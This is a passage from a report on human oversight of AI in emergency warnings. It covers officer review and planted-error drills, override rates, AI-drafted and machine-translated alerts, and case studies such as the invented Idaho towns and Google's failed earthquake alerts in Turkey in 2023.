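| Information on screen | Each AI output appears beside the age of its data, the latest gauge readings and a physics-based forecast | A forecaster with unlimited time cannot find a planted error from the screen |
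| Time allowed | The officer decides within the limit for that danger | In any quarter, more than 5 per cent of decisions pass to a deputy or go out by default because time ran out |
| Stop and cancel | One action stops an alert, or cancels it for every recipient over the channels that carried it | In a monthly test, any recipient still has a live alert on screen after the time limit |
| Fallback | An alarm sounds within a minute if the AI stops or its data are stale, and staff can then work without it | After an unannounced shutdown, staff take more than 10 minutes to issue a test alert |

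The training clause includes examples of system failures because research cited by the EDPS found that exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. An officer who has only seen the system succeed has little idea what a failure looks like. The supplier should provide examples of the system's known failures, and the authority should add its own.

Staffing matters most when many alerts arrive at once. Suppose a storm triggers six flash flood alerts at the same time, each with a two-minute veto window, and the officer needs two minutes to review one. The other five go out unreviewed. If alerts needed prior approval, those five would wait instead, for up to 12 minutes. The authority can keep more staff awake, let the officer make a single decision for the whole storm, or accept that the surplus alerts will go out automatically and write this into the authority table. Without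 a written rule, alerts go out unreviewed on the busiest night of the year but are still recorded as reviewed.

Testing the screen helps show whether an officer missed a fault because of a bad display or carelessness. If an expert with several hours to look can't tell from the screen that a gauge has frozen, no duty officer will in two minutes, and the authority needs to improve the screen before it improves training.

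The monthly cancellation test should include everyone who can act on an alert, such as the police control room, the broadcaster, the siren operator and the bus company. It should also include people who receive alerts second-hand, since that is how the Baltimore County alert spread. Test messages should go only to these organisations, not to the public.

The fallback clause is there because, as EDPS points out, even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it an explicit way to pass the case to a person. That person must also still be able to do the job. EDPS attributes the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 partly to pilots who relied on the automated systems without understanding them well enough to fly manually when the systems failed. Forecasters who have not drawn a warning area by hand for two years may have a similar problem, so the shutdown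 drill should end with them producing a complete alert and a map.

### Planting errors in drills

A system could meet all these clauses while officers still approved bad alerts. The direct test is to give officers alerts with known errors and count how many they catch. Security screening already uses a version of this test, called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts fictional but realistic threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them.

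A planted error must be something a competent officer could detect from the evidence available at the time. An alert for a 30 per cent chance of flooding is not an error just because the river stayed within its banks. For the town, suitable errors include:

- a gauge that jumps two metres while its neighbours stay flat;
- yesterday's forecast with today's date on it;
- a warning area that leaves out one bank of the river;
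- a rising river for which the system proposes no alert.

Missed events are easy to leave out of a drill. An officer who only approves or rejects proposed alerts gets no prompt about a flood that the system has missed, so a drill made up only of proposed alerts would not test for misses.

Drills also need to include correct alerts, because an officer who stopped every alert would catch every error. In the earlier review example, even instant review does more harm than good once officers wrongly stop about 9 per cent of correct alerts, so a limit of 5 per cent leaves some margin.

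Suppose the town requires officers to catch at least 85 per cent of errors, and plants 60. They catch 54, or 90 per cent, which looks like a pass. But the Wilson interval used earlier for floods runs from about 80 to 95 per cent, so the true rate could easily be below 85. To establish 85 per cent with 60 errors, the officers must catch 57. The town can define three results in advance:

| Caught out of 60 | 95 per cent interval | Result |
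|---|---|---|
| 57 or more | Entirely above 85 per cent | Pass |
| 46 to 56 | Includes 85 per cent | Not established; plant more errors |
| 45 or fewer | Entirely below 85 per cent | Fail |

This is a demanding test. A team that catches 90 per cent of errors on average would reach 57 only about one time in seven, and a team that catches 95 per cent would do so about two times in three. With 200 planted errors, a score of 90 per cent is just enough to establish that a team catches at least 85 per cent. The authority should fix the number of rounds beforehand, because a team that can repeat the test until it passes will eventually pass by chance.

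The test also needs enough correct alerts. If officers wrongly stop 2 out of 150, the upper end of the confidence interval is 4.7 per cent, within the 5 per cent limit. Divided among six officers, 60 errors and 150 correct alerts come to 35 cases per officer, which fit into a few sessions over a year.

The interval also assumes that the results are independent, but 60 results from six officers with ten errors each are not. If one officer never looks at the date of the forecast, that officer will miss the same kind of error every time. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one officer's results, the 60 results provide about as much information as 60/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 32, independent ones. Breaking the results down by type of error leaves even fewer for each type. Catching 15 out of 15 frozen gauges would not establish an 85 per cent catch rate for that type of error, although catching 22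 out of 22 would.

A more serious limitation is that officers in a drill know that errors are coming. In the town's drill, more than a quarter of the cases are wrong, while on real shifts months may pass without an error. EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when failures are rare. The drill therefore gives roughly an upper limit on what officers would catch on a night shift in a quiet month. For a more realistic estimate, the authority can insert a few errors at random on ordinary shifts, as airports do with X-ray images.

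Planting errors on live shifts is riskier for a warning centre than for an airport. A planted alert could reach the public, and in Hawaii a drill that sounded real led an officer to send the public a missile warning. The software that sends alerts should therefore block every planted case, whatever the officer presses. An officer might also dismiss a real flood as another test. The authority should stop planting cases as soon as a real danger starts to develop, and tell officers to treat every alert as real.

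Somebody other than the supplier should choose the errors used in drills, because the supplier benefits from easy ones. The authority should use the drill scores to improve the screen, the training and the rota before it considers disciplining anyone. Otherwise, officers will learn to pass drills and hide real mistakes.

When the system issues alerts automatically, there is no approval step to test. The drill should instead present false alerts as already sent and time how long the duty seismologist takes to cancel them.

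### What override rates mean

Authorities often track how frequently officers reject the AI's proposals, because software can count this without any drill. The figure is hard to interpret. If a share e of proposals is wrong, and officers stop a share c of the wrong ones and a share w of the correct ones, the override rate is

e × c + (1 − e) × w.

An override rate of 5 per cent could come from a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time and officers who catch 90 per cent of its errors and stop 0.5 per cent of correct alerts. It could also come from a system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time and officers who catch only 15 per cent of its errors and stop 0.7 per cent of correct alerts. A drill would quickly distinguish the two, because the officers' catch rates differ so much.

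An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers exercise any judgement of their own. That is a good question, but this figure alone is not enough to answer it. Officers may rarely override a system because it is excellent, because they trust it too much, because they have no time to check it, or because their managers dislike overrides.

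A very high override rate may mean that the system is poor, that officers distrust it, or that the alert threshold is low. If the system proposes alerts at a 30 per cent probability, seven in ten will be false alarms, and an officer with perfect foresight would cancel all seven. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1 per cent of alerts needed the police, so the correct override rate was about 99 per cent. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would have been right about 99 times in 100 and would have had almost the same override rate as a careful colleague. Distinguishing the two would require planting test alerts with images of real guns.

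An authority should therefore treat a sudden change in the override rate as a reason to examine individual decisions. It should not set a target for the rate, because officers can meet any target by overriding at random. It should judge each decision by what the officer knew at the time. For example, Hurricane Melissa reached Category 5, but that alone does not make Papin's initial caution a mistake, because the track was still uncertain.

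## Checking alerts that AI writes or translates

A duty officer can judge a forecast correctly and still send a message that residents don't understand. Agencies want AI to help with the wording because people often write alerts badly. In an interview for Creative Good's *Disaster alerts reveal a better way to design tech*, Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist at the University at Albany, explains that emergency managers too often have to type into a blank text box, with no suggested phrases, while dealing with the disaster.

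### What an alert should contain

Sutton lists six elements. Here they are applied to the example town's river flood:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source | Town Civil Protection: |
| Hazard | The river will flood |
| Location | Mill Street and Quay Road |
| Time | from about 6 pm today, |
| Consequences | with water up to a metre deep in homes. |
| Protective action | Leave before 4 pm and go to Hill School. |

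In her 2025 testimony to the US House of Representatives, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton counts the hazard and its consequences as one element. She reports that only 8.5 per cent of the alerts US authorities sent to phones between 2012 and 2022 contained every element on the list. For much of that period, the networks carried only 90 characters per alert. They now carry 360, which is more than enough for the flood alert above, but many authorities still send 90-character alerts. Sutton cites research in which people who received such short messages were slower to act.

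Jargon is another problem. Some US authorities tell residents that a wildfire is at "level 3", while neighbouring authorities use "Go Status" for much the same thing. In a study that Sutton co-wrote, many people could not tell whether "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" meant prepare to leave or leave at once. A sample alert in Snair, Miller and Erwin's *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* is worse, telling everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", which means that people near a chemical leak should stay indoors.

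Training does little to correct this. Before a US authority can send phone alerts, one person has to take a two-hour online course and one has to show they can send a message. The monthly proficiency test checks the software, and an official can pass it by sending "Test, Test, Test".

The 8.5 per cent figure measures whether alerts were complete, not whether they were right. Valencia's text telling people to stay at home could have contained all six elements. Sutton has an interest in the remedy, since she co-designed a tool called the Message Design Dashboard and runs a business that trains authorities. But the dashboard works by prompting the writer for each element in turn, which doesn't require AI to write anything. An authority whose alerts are merely incomplete should try a form with six boxes before a chatbot, which could invent details such as a street name.

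### AI drafts in the CrisiText experiments

The largest test of AI drafting is *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025). The team took descriptions of nearly 18,000 emergencies of 13 kinds from an archive of US alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, turned each description into a sequence of events and wrote a message for each event. Its instructions included FEMA's official safety advice and writing guidelines that Sutton co-wrote.

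Two crisis communication experts then checked 1,000 of the messages. They found wrong advice in five (0.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.2 to 1.2 per cent) and made small corrections to 38. A service that sent 2,000 such messages a year without checking them would give the public wrong advice about ten times.

Gonella and colleagues also tested how well a model writes messages for a kind of emergency it has not been trained on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on two of three kinds (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather) and had it write messages for the third. The model described the unfamiliar danger fairly well but was much worse at saying what to do. Its descriptions scored 0.51 and its advice 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the reference message.

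When the researchers supplied FEMA's instructions, the advice score rose only to 0.27. But the score is crude because it measures shared words, and good advice can be phrased in many ways. When a larger AI model compared the messages, it picked those written with the instructions in 63 per cent of tornado cases, 71 per cent of winter weather cases and 74 per cent of attacks. The larger model's choices had matched those of human raters 83 per cent of the time, but on the easier task of telling good messages from deliberately bad ones.

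The team also trained a model to repair flawed messages. The judge preferred the repaired version's advice in 85 per cent of cases. In another 13 per cent, it preferred the advice in the original, which had a poor tone but correct instructions. Automatic editing may therefore sometimes spoil correct advice.

Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to check factual accuracy and say their work should assist experts rather than replace them. Current models write much better than the two they used, but no model can reliably identify Hill School as the shelter unless the town supplies that fact. The protective action should therefore come from the town's evacuation plan, word for word, and the AI should write only the text around it.

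### England's flood alert assistant

The software company Intersec (2026) says that its Smart Alert Assistant lets duty officers in England write a flood warning in seconds instead of minutes, and that a person always oversees the result. It also says that the UN partners' 2026 report on AI in warning systems features the tool. Intersec gives no test results.

The Environment Agency, which issues England's flood warnings, does not appear to have published its own account of the assistant. The closest official document is *Next Service Warning* (2025), a July 2025 government assessment of the agency's new warning system. It confirms that the agency bought the duty officers' software from Intersec, that the officers draft and issue the warnings themselves, and that the system should make messages simpler and more consistent across the country. It doesn't mention an AI assistant, which may have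 been added later.

The claim that officers oversee every warning is plausible, but nobody outside the company has shown how many errors they catch. The agency says it draws on AI guidance that includes the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Environment Agency*. A record published under that standard would be a natural place to report the results of a drill with planted errors.

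The value of the time saved depends on how soon the danger will arrive. Saving three minutes hardly matters for a river flood a day away, but for a flash flood an hour away, it is two-thirds of the 4.5 minutes that review could usefully take in the earlier example. The authority gains most if officers use the saved time to check the draft.

### Invented towns in Idaho

On 3 January 2026, the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map included two towns that do not exist. It gave "Orangeotild" a 10 per cent chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the area of stronger gusts. *Incident 1332* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records the case, and Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’*, in The Washington Post, gives the fullest account.

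The Weather Service confirmed to the newspaper that the office had used AI to make the base map, the background for the forecast. Several other names on the map were misspelled or in the wrong place. A spokeswoman said the office had corrected the map quickly, but the office did not delete the post until Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it.

The Weather Service said its staff do not commonly use AI for public material, though it does not forbid them to. The previous November, its Rapid City office had posted a forecast image with misspelled place names and the Google Gemini logo, but the agency did not confirm that AI had produced it. A former official, John Sokich, told Mellen that the service's policy is to label experimental products and that leaving the label off was probably an oversight. A label would have done little to help residents find misspelled towns on the map.

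The winds were mild and the mistake was funny, so it probably did no direct harm. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen that he did not think anyone would use generative AI for a forecast that directly affected public safety, but an official in Alabama did so nine months later.

### A "sting jet" in Alabama

Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026 as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager in Alabama wanted local organisations to focus on the risk to his county, so he asked a chatbot for help and published the graphic it produced. The graphic showed where the hurricane might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind that meteorologists know mainly from storms outside the tropics.

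A meteorologist saw that the graphic was wrong and called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," Myers told Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* Her account is second-hand and does not establish whether anyone acted on the graphic.

This error is harder to catch than the Idaho one. Software could have rejected Whata Bod by checking it against an official list of place names. A graphic that shows real places under a danger no forecaster has predicted would pass that check. To catch it, the county would have needed a rule that every danger in a public message must appear in the official forecast, and someone other than the author to apply it.

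Banning chatbots may not stop staff from using them. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not let staff use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts believe many already do. An official with an approved tool, built around the checks below, has less reason to use a private one during a hurricane.

Automatic summaries can fail in a similar way. On 30 January 2026, an alert app told some residents around Frederick, Colorado, that firefighters were tackling a "commercial blaze" downtown. The app used AI to summarise emergency radio traffic and had mistaken a training exercise for a real fire, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026).

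### Machine translation at the US National Weather Service

About 26 million people in the United States have limited English. For years, bilingual forecasters translated warnings for some of them on top of their normal work. The Weather Service began its AI translation programme in 2021 and later hired LILT, a translation company, to adapt its models to weather language.

*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot in San Juan, Puerto Rico. LILT's software reused any sentence a person had already approved and drafted the rest for a forecaster to edit. Translating a public hurricane advisory had taken 45 minutes to an hour, but by 2023 it took five to seven minutes.

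The same pilot produced the programme's best-known accuracy figures, 95 per cent in 2022 and 99 per cent in 2023. LILT's own measure compares the words the model suggests with the words the human editor finally chooses. Even if 99 per cent of words were right, about a third of 40-word alerts (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) would contain at least one word that an editor would change, though most of those changes would be harmless.

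LILT does not calculate this score when its software translates without an editor, which is how the Weather Service produces its automated warnings. According to the National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations*, an office issues a text in English, the models translate it, and the translation appears on the public website in near real time. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues publish no error rate for these translations.

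The programme relies on back-translation. A second AI model, without the special training, translates the text back into English, and software scores how closely the result matches the original. In one example, the first model translated "Tropical Weather Outlook" into exactly the Spanish a human translator had chosen. The second model translated that back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics", and four of the five scores were bad. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues note that very short phrases distort some of the scores, and they rely mainly on two of the five. Even so, a low score is only a reason for a person to check the translation.

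A correct translation can also fail if readers don't know the word. The San Juan forecasters had always called a thunderstorm a *tronada*, which Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognise, so the national model uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*. Other companies' software can then introduce errors. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post from the National Hurricane Center back into English and turned "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness".

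Each translation on the website comes with a notice that it may contain errors or omissions and that the English text is the authorised version. The notice is honest but useless to someone who can't read the English. Omissions are especially dangerous because the rest of the text still reads smoothly.

### The 2025 interruption and the programme's present state

The translations stopped at the start of April 2025 because the contract with LILT had lapsed. PBS News' *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* reported that severe weather was threatening large parts of the country that week. On 24 April the government announced that it had reinstated the contract and expected the service back by 28 April, according to Eos (2025).

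Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the new contract reduced the annual amount from about $1 million to $600,000, that the agency could not start on new languages before April 2026, and that it had limited ability to improve its existing models. An authority that depends on a supplier for translation needs a store of approved translations to use when the contract or the internet connection fails.

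*Weather Safety* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the National Weather Service's AI translation project had no documented, measurable performance goals. The Weather Service agreed to write a new plan, and GAO lists its recommendation as still open. According to the report, about a quarter of forecast offices took part in December 2025, with translations into five languages. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026), a later conference poster, reports 31 offices and up to 12 languages. The National Hurricane Center has also issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season.

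None of this covers emergency alerts sent to phones. The Weather Service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish, but the Spanish comes from templates that people wrote in advance, partly because phone networks cannot carry all the necessary characters. Between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities, which order evacuations, sent most of their phone alerts only in English. From 2028, phone companies will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages.

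### Whether people trust AI-written alerts

A translated alert also has to persuade people. Researchers at the University of Texas worked with the city of Austin on a chatbot for emergency messages in several languages. They surveyed residents who speak Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about AI and trust in government. In February 2025 they also ran emergency preparedness advertisements on Facebook, some written by AI and some by people. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* reports that the AI-written advertisements caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, suggests that feeling safe may make people less inclined to prepare.

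This comparison is weak support for AI-written alerts. The university's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and results from advertisements about preparing for cold weather may not apply to evacuation orders. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees each advertisement, so the two versions may have reached different people. The researchers compared messages, not labels, so the results don't show what would happen if an alert were labeled as AI-written. The researchers also had trouble with translation, especially with regional variations and words with no English equivalent.

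The experiment *To run or not to run* is designed to answer the question about labels. Its 420 participants, from a disaster-prone community, see a social media post ordering them to evacuate before a hurricane. The post comes from either an AI system or a person, with or without a mistake. This design can separate distrust of AI in general from a harsher reaction to AI's mistakes.

Even so, the experiment is small for the decision an authority has to make. About 210 people saw each source, so it could measure a difference in the share who intend to evacuate only to within about 10 percentage points either way. If a label deterred 5 per cent of the example town's 40,000 residents from evacuating, that would be 2,000 people, and the experiment could easily miss the effect. People may also act differently in a real flood than they say they would in an on-screen experiment.

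### Checking one alert

Suppose the town uses AI to draft its flood alert in English and translate it into Spanish. The draft ends with an extra sentence, "Keep away from the bank." Because the alert is an evacuation order, the head of civil protection must approve it, and the decision passes to a deputy after 20 minutes.

The duty officer first fills in the fields that the AI may not change. The streets come from the warning area on the map, the times from the approved forecast, and the action from the evacuation plan. The software rejects any draft that alters these fields, for instance by changing "before 4 pm" to "this afternoon". It also rejects any draft that mentions a danger not in the forecast, so it would have blocked the one that mentioned a sting jet.

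Next, the software compares every place name with the official list. This check would reject "Quayside Road", which does not exist. But it would accept Mill Lane, a real street on the safe side of the river, so the software must also check that each street the alert tells people to leave is inside the warning area. Pictures should likewise use the town's official map as their background.

The AI then translates the text into Spanish. Locking the figure 4 does not protect the word in front of it, and the translation might tell people to leave *a partir de las 4*, from 4 o'clock onwards. Back-translation would show this mistake, because the second model would return "from 4 pm" instead of "before 4 pm". But back-translation could easily miss a mistake in the text's last sentence. If the AI translates "bank" as *banco*, a place that keeps money, the second model will turn *banco* back into "bank",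 and the English will match the original.

A fluent speaker would notice a translation error at once, so the town should have one on call for each of its main languages, preferably from the community that will read the alert. The reviewer reads the Spanish translation before seeing the English, and writes down what the danger is, where and when it will strike, and what to do. The officer then compares these answers with the locked fields to catch any sentence the translation dropped.

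Finally, the head of civil protection reads the English text and the reviewer's answers and decides whether the instruction suits the danger. Valencia's advice to stay at home could have passed every earlier check. Once approved, the text is final in both languages. If AI changes it later, it goes back for review, which also keeps the town within the exemption in Article 50(4).

| Check | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
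|---|---|---|
| Locked fields | "This afternoon" for "before 4 pm" | A wrong time in the forecast itself |
| Place names and map | Quayside Road; Mill Lane | A warning area that someone drew too small |
| Back-translation | "From 4 pm" for "before 4 pm" | *Banco* for a river bank |
| Fluent speaker | *Banco*; a missing sentence | Advice that is clear but dangerous |
| Approval | Advice that doesn't suit the danger | An error in a language the approver can't read |

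These checks matter more as the number of languages grows. Suppose one English draft in 200 contains wrong advice, as in CrisiText, and one translation in 100 contains a serious error. If the errors are independent, about 5 per cent of alerts issued in English and five other languages will have a serious error in at least one version (1 − 0.995 × 0.99⁵).

The town also needs to measure its own error rate, because the Weather Service has published none for automatic translation that the town could use. Fluent speakers can check a sample of past alerts and count those in which the danger, place, time or action is wrong or missing. If they find no errors in 300 translations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3 per cent. The town should repeat the count for each language and whenever the supplier changes the model.

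If the Spanish reviewer does not answer within ten minutes, the town should send the English alert anyway, along with a Spanish version made only of sentences that fluent speakers approved in advance, with blanks for the streets and times. This version would leave out the sentence about the bank, but it would still tell people to leave, when to go and where. For an earthquake or a flash flood, when there isn't time to wait ten minutes, the town should use only prepared sentences in every language, including English.

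## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

A town that counts its translation errors must also decide who sees the count. A duty officer with two minutes to veto a warning, a resident woken at 3 a.m. and an auditor with a month can't use the same information, so publishing everything the town knows isn't enough.

The duty officer needs to know how uncertain the forecast is, which inputs are missing and which of the model's known weaknesses affect it. A forecast of "60 per cent" is less useful than "60 per cent, without the upstream gauge, which stopped reporting at 21:40". The screen should show a weakness only when it applies, for example when the river is about to rise above any level in the training data.

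Residents need to know who issued the alert, how certain the danger is and how the system has performed before. The performance record doesn't fit in a phone alert, so it belongs on a web page that people can read before an emergency. Counts are clearer than percentages: "In the past 1,000 days we warned of 8 out of 10 floods in time, and 4 of our 12 alerts were false alarms." A label saying that AI wrote the alert gives residents none of this information. Public bodies can also explain systems they don't run. The Alaska Earthquake Center, for example, tells residents in *Google expands earthquake alert coverage* that Google's alerts reach only Android phones with the feature switched on, and that people close to the epicentre would get little or no warning.

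To reconstruct what happened, auditors and researchers need the model version, its training data, the thresholds in force, the logs and a record of each event. The event record should list what the system estimated and when, what it sent to whom, and how the hazard then developed. Good records let outsiders run their own tests. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of ground motion from Turkey's 2023 earthquakes to simulate how much warning a conventional system could have given, including delays in delivering the alerts. Outsiders can check a company's real alerts in this way only if the company releases its records, which took Google more than two years in Turkey's case.

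### Google's alerts in Turkey, February 2023

Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in phones that are plugged in and lying still. When many phones detect shaking at the same time, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude and alert phones further away. People who should expect weak shaking get a "Be Aware" message, an ordinary notification that stays silent if the phone is on Do Not Disturb. People who should expect stronger shaking get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm whatever the phone's settings.

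At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed nine hours later, and together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google's earthquake alert system was running, and more than 70 per cent of Turkey's phones used Android. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A magnitude 4.9 earthquake releases about 1/22,000 of the energy of a 7.8. Google sent 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake. About half a million people got the lower-level alert, which would not have woken most of them. For the second earthquake, the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million lower-level alerts.

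That summer, Google maintained that it had alerted millions, but BBC reporters who visited three cities and spoke to hundreds of people found no one who got a warning before the first earthquake, according to PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*. Micah Berman, who led the product, said he was "confident that this system fired and sent alerts", as quoted in IntelliNews' *Google alert system failed to warn people of Turkey earthquakes*. Android Authority's *Android's earthquake alerts may have failed in Turkey* (2023) describes the evidence Google offered, which was 13 social media posts. Only one mentioned a warning for the first earthquake, and the person who posted it wasn't sure of having received one. Google also cited user surveys but would not share the details. The company told the BBC that the system had "performed well". In a written statement,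 it said that the system had "detected both major earthquakes" and that people may not notice an alert at night.

The claim about detection was true but did not answer the question, because a system can detect a magnitude 7.8 earthquake and still fail to warn people if it estimates the magnitude at 4.9. The claim about millions of alerts does not match Google's later figure of half a million for the first earthquake.

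Google's researchers published an account of the failure in the journal *Science* in July 2025, nearly two and a half years after the earthquakes. The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* summarises the three causes they found:

- The system evaluated too short a stretch of data to capture the earthquake's full strength.
- Too many phones supplied unreliable readings, for instance because someone had moved or dropped them.
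- The weaker alerts made phones vibrate, and this vibration confused the detection software.

After changing the software, the researchers reran the first earthquake through it. This time it produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million lower-level alerts, with up to 35 seconds' warning for those at most risk. The simulation shows that the phones' data contained enough information for a far better warning. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in the next great earthquake, because the researchers already knew the right answer for this one.

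In reply, Google told the BBC that all earthquake warning systems are hard to tune for the largest events, and that its own supplements national systems. The technical point is fair, because the fault took about 80 seconds to finish breaking, along 350 km, and a useful alert has to go out long before anyone can know the final magnitude. But a much smaller system did better that night. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) examines Earthquake Network, an app with about 33,000 users in Turkey. The app detected the first earthquake from 20 phones and sent its strongest warning to 382 people, almost as many as Google reached with its top alert.

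That paper came out about a year after the earthquake and included the app's failures. Users in Antakya, where the shaking was among the worst, got a warning of only moderate shaking. The app's Turkish users then rose from 33,000 to 225,000 within hours, which overloaded the servers, and the app missed the second earthquake.

People in the Turkish cities already knew they had received no warning, so Google's assurances could mislead only people elsewhere, including officials deciding whether their own country needed a warning system. By the end of 2023, Google's system was active in 98 countries. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that some governments might think "Google's doing it, so we don't have to". Nobody has shown that any government reasoned this way, or that the delay caused deaths. Still, USGS published a preliminary explanation of ShakeAlert's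 false alert within six weeks, so a useful account doesn't have to take years.

The system that failed used conventional signal-processing rules rather than a trained AI model, and Google was only beginning to add AI to it in 2025, according to The Decoder. Disclosure failed because only the operator held the evidence, which can happen with any technology.

### What Google has published since

Google has disclosed much more since 2025, though its most prominent figures are still the favourable ones. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), the company's announcement of the *Science* paper, reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. It describes three successful warnings and does not mention the 2023 failure. The median also reveals little about errors in the largest earthquakes, because it would barely change if one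 estimate in a hundred were wrong by three magnitude units.

The most detailed later account covers the magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Marmara Sea, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, report in the abstract of *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system achieved "90% true positives and 99% precision overall". Both figures are for the lower alert and describe geographical coverage. The first means that 90 per cent of the people in the shaken area lived where a timely alert would have reached an online Android phone.

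| | Be Aware | Take Action |
|---|---|---|
| People who should have been covered | About 40 million | About 8 million |
| Lived where the alert came in time | 90 per cent | Almost none |
| Lived where it came late | Very few | About 117,000, from 7 to 18 seconds after the stronger shaking arrived |

The system's final magnitude estimate was 6.04, less than 0.2 too low, but that error made the Take Action area far too small. Most of the 8 million had already received the lower alert, and the earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night the lower alert would not have woken most people, and that judging the system by the volume of such alerts "obscures critical performance gaps". They deserve credit for reporting this, but a government official who read only the abstract would not learn it.

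Even simple figures need definitions. Stogaitis reports that the first Marmara alert went out 8.0 seconds after the earthquake began, and counts 11 million alerts. Mousavi and colleagues report that it went out in under six seconds, and count 16 million people. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of about seven seconds. They may be timing different steps or using revised data. An event record should therefore give separate times for detecting the danger, sending the alert and displaying it on phones.

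Wang and colleagues also examined 511 social media posts about the Marmara alerts, many with screenshots. The alerts showed the magnitude estimated when they were sent, and the system's first estimate was 4.83. A number that low could reassure someone who is about to feel a magnitude 6.2 earthquake. An alert should leave out the first magnitude or describe it as an early estimate that may rise.

Within five days of the deadly earthquakes in Venezuela on 24 June 2026, the press had reported Google's count of 11.4 million people alerted (Nield, 2026, *Got an Android phone?*). Counting alerts is quick because the servers that send them keep a log. The figure of 469 would have come from the same kind of log, but finding out why it was so low took research. Any reporting rule should treat the count and the cause separately.

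*Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the system covered more than 200 countries and regions and had sent over a billion alerts since 2021. Neither number measures how often the right people got the right alert in time. In 2025 the BBC asked Google how the system had performed in that year's Myanmar earthquake, but had received no reply by publication. Tobin, quoted in TechSpot's *Google using two billion Android phones detect earthquakes*, credits the company with "tangible positive results" since 2023.

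### Explaining an output and documenting a system

Suppliers often respond to demands for transparency by offering explanations. An explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as "60 per cent, mainly because the upstream gauge rose 1.2 metres in three hours". Documentation describes the whole system, including the data it learned from, its past results and the conditions in which it fails.

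In Turkey, an explanation of the output would have been useless or even misleading. It might have stated that the shaking detected by the phones matched a magnitude of 4.9, which would have sounded reasonable. Documentation could have recorded that the software used only a short stretch of data, while the largest earthquakes grow for more than a minute. Someone reading that in 2022 could have asked how the software would perform in a magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

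The case for showing explanations is stronger on the duty officer's screen, where they might expose a bad input, but it is uncertain whether they help someone in a hurry. The clinicians whom simple explanations misled in the earlier experiment were reading case notes rather than monitoring a flood. Research on AI advice in general suggests a trade-off between speed and care. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that people who see the AI's answer only after giving their own over-rely on it less often but take longer.

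An authority can at least calculate how much an explanation must improve an officer's decisions to justify the time it takes to read. In the earlier review example, with an hour of lead time, an extra half-minute of review reduces protection by 5.88 × 0.5/60 = 0.049. Each extra percentage point of false alarms that the officer stops avoids a loss of 0.7 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.007. If a 30-second explanation helps only with false alarms, the officer must therefore stop at least 7 more in every 100 to justify it, say 87 instead of 80. With a day of lead time, a third of a percentage point is enough. An explanation can also help the officer stop fewer correct alerts. Each percentage point fewer avoids a loss of 0.3 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.06, so even with an hour of lead time, an improvement of less than one point makes up for the half-minute.

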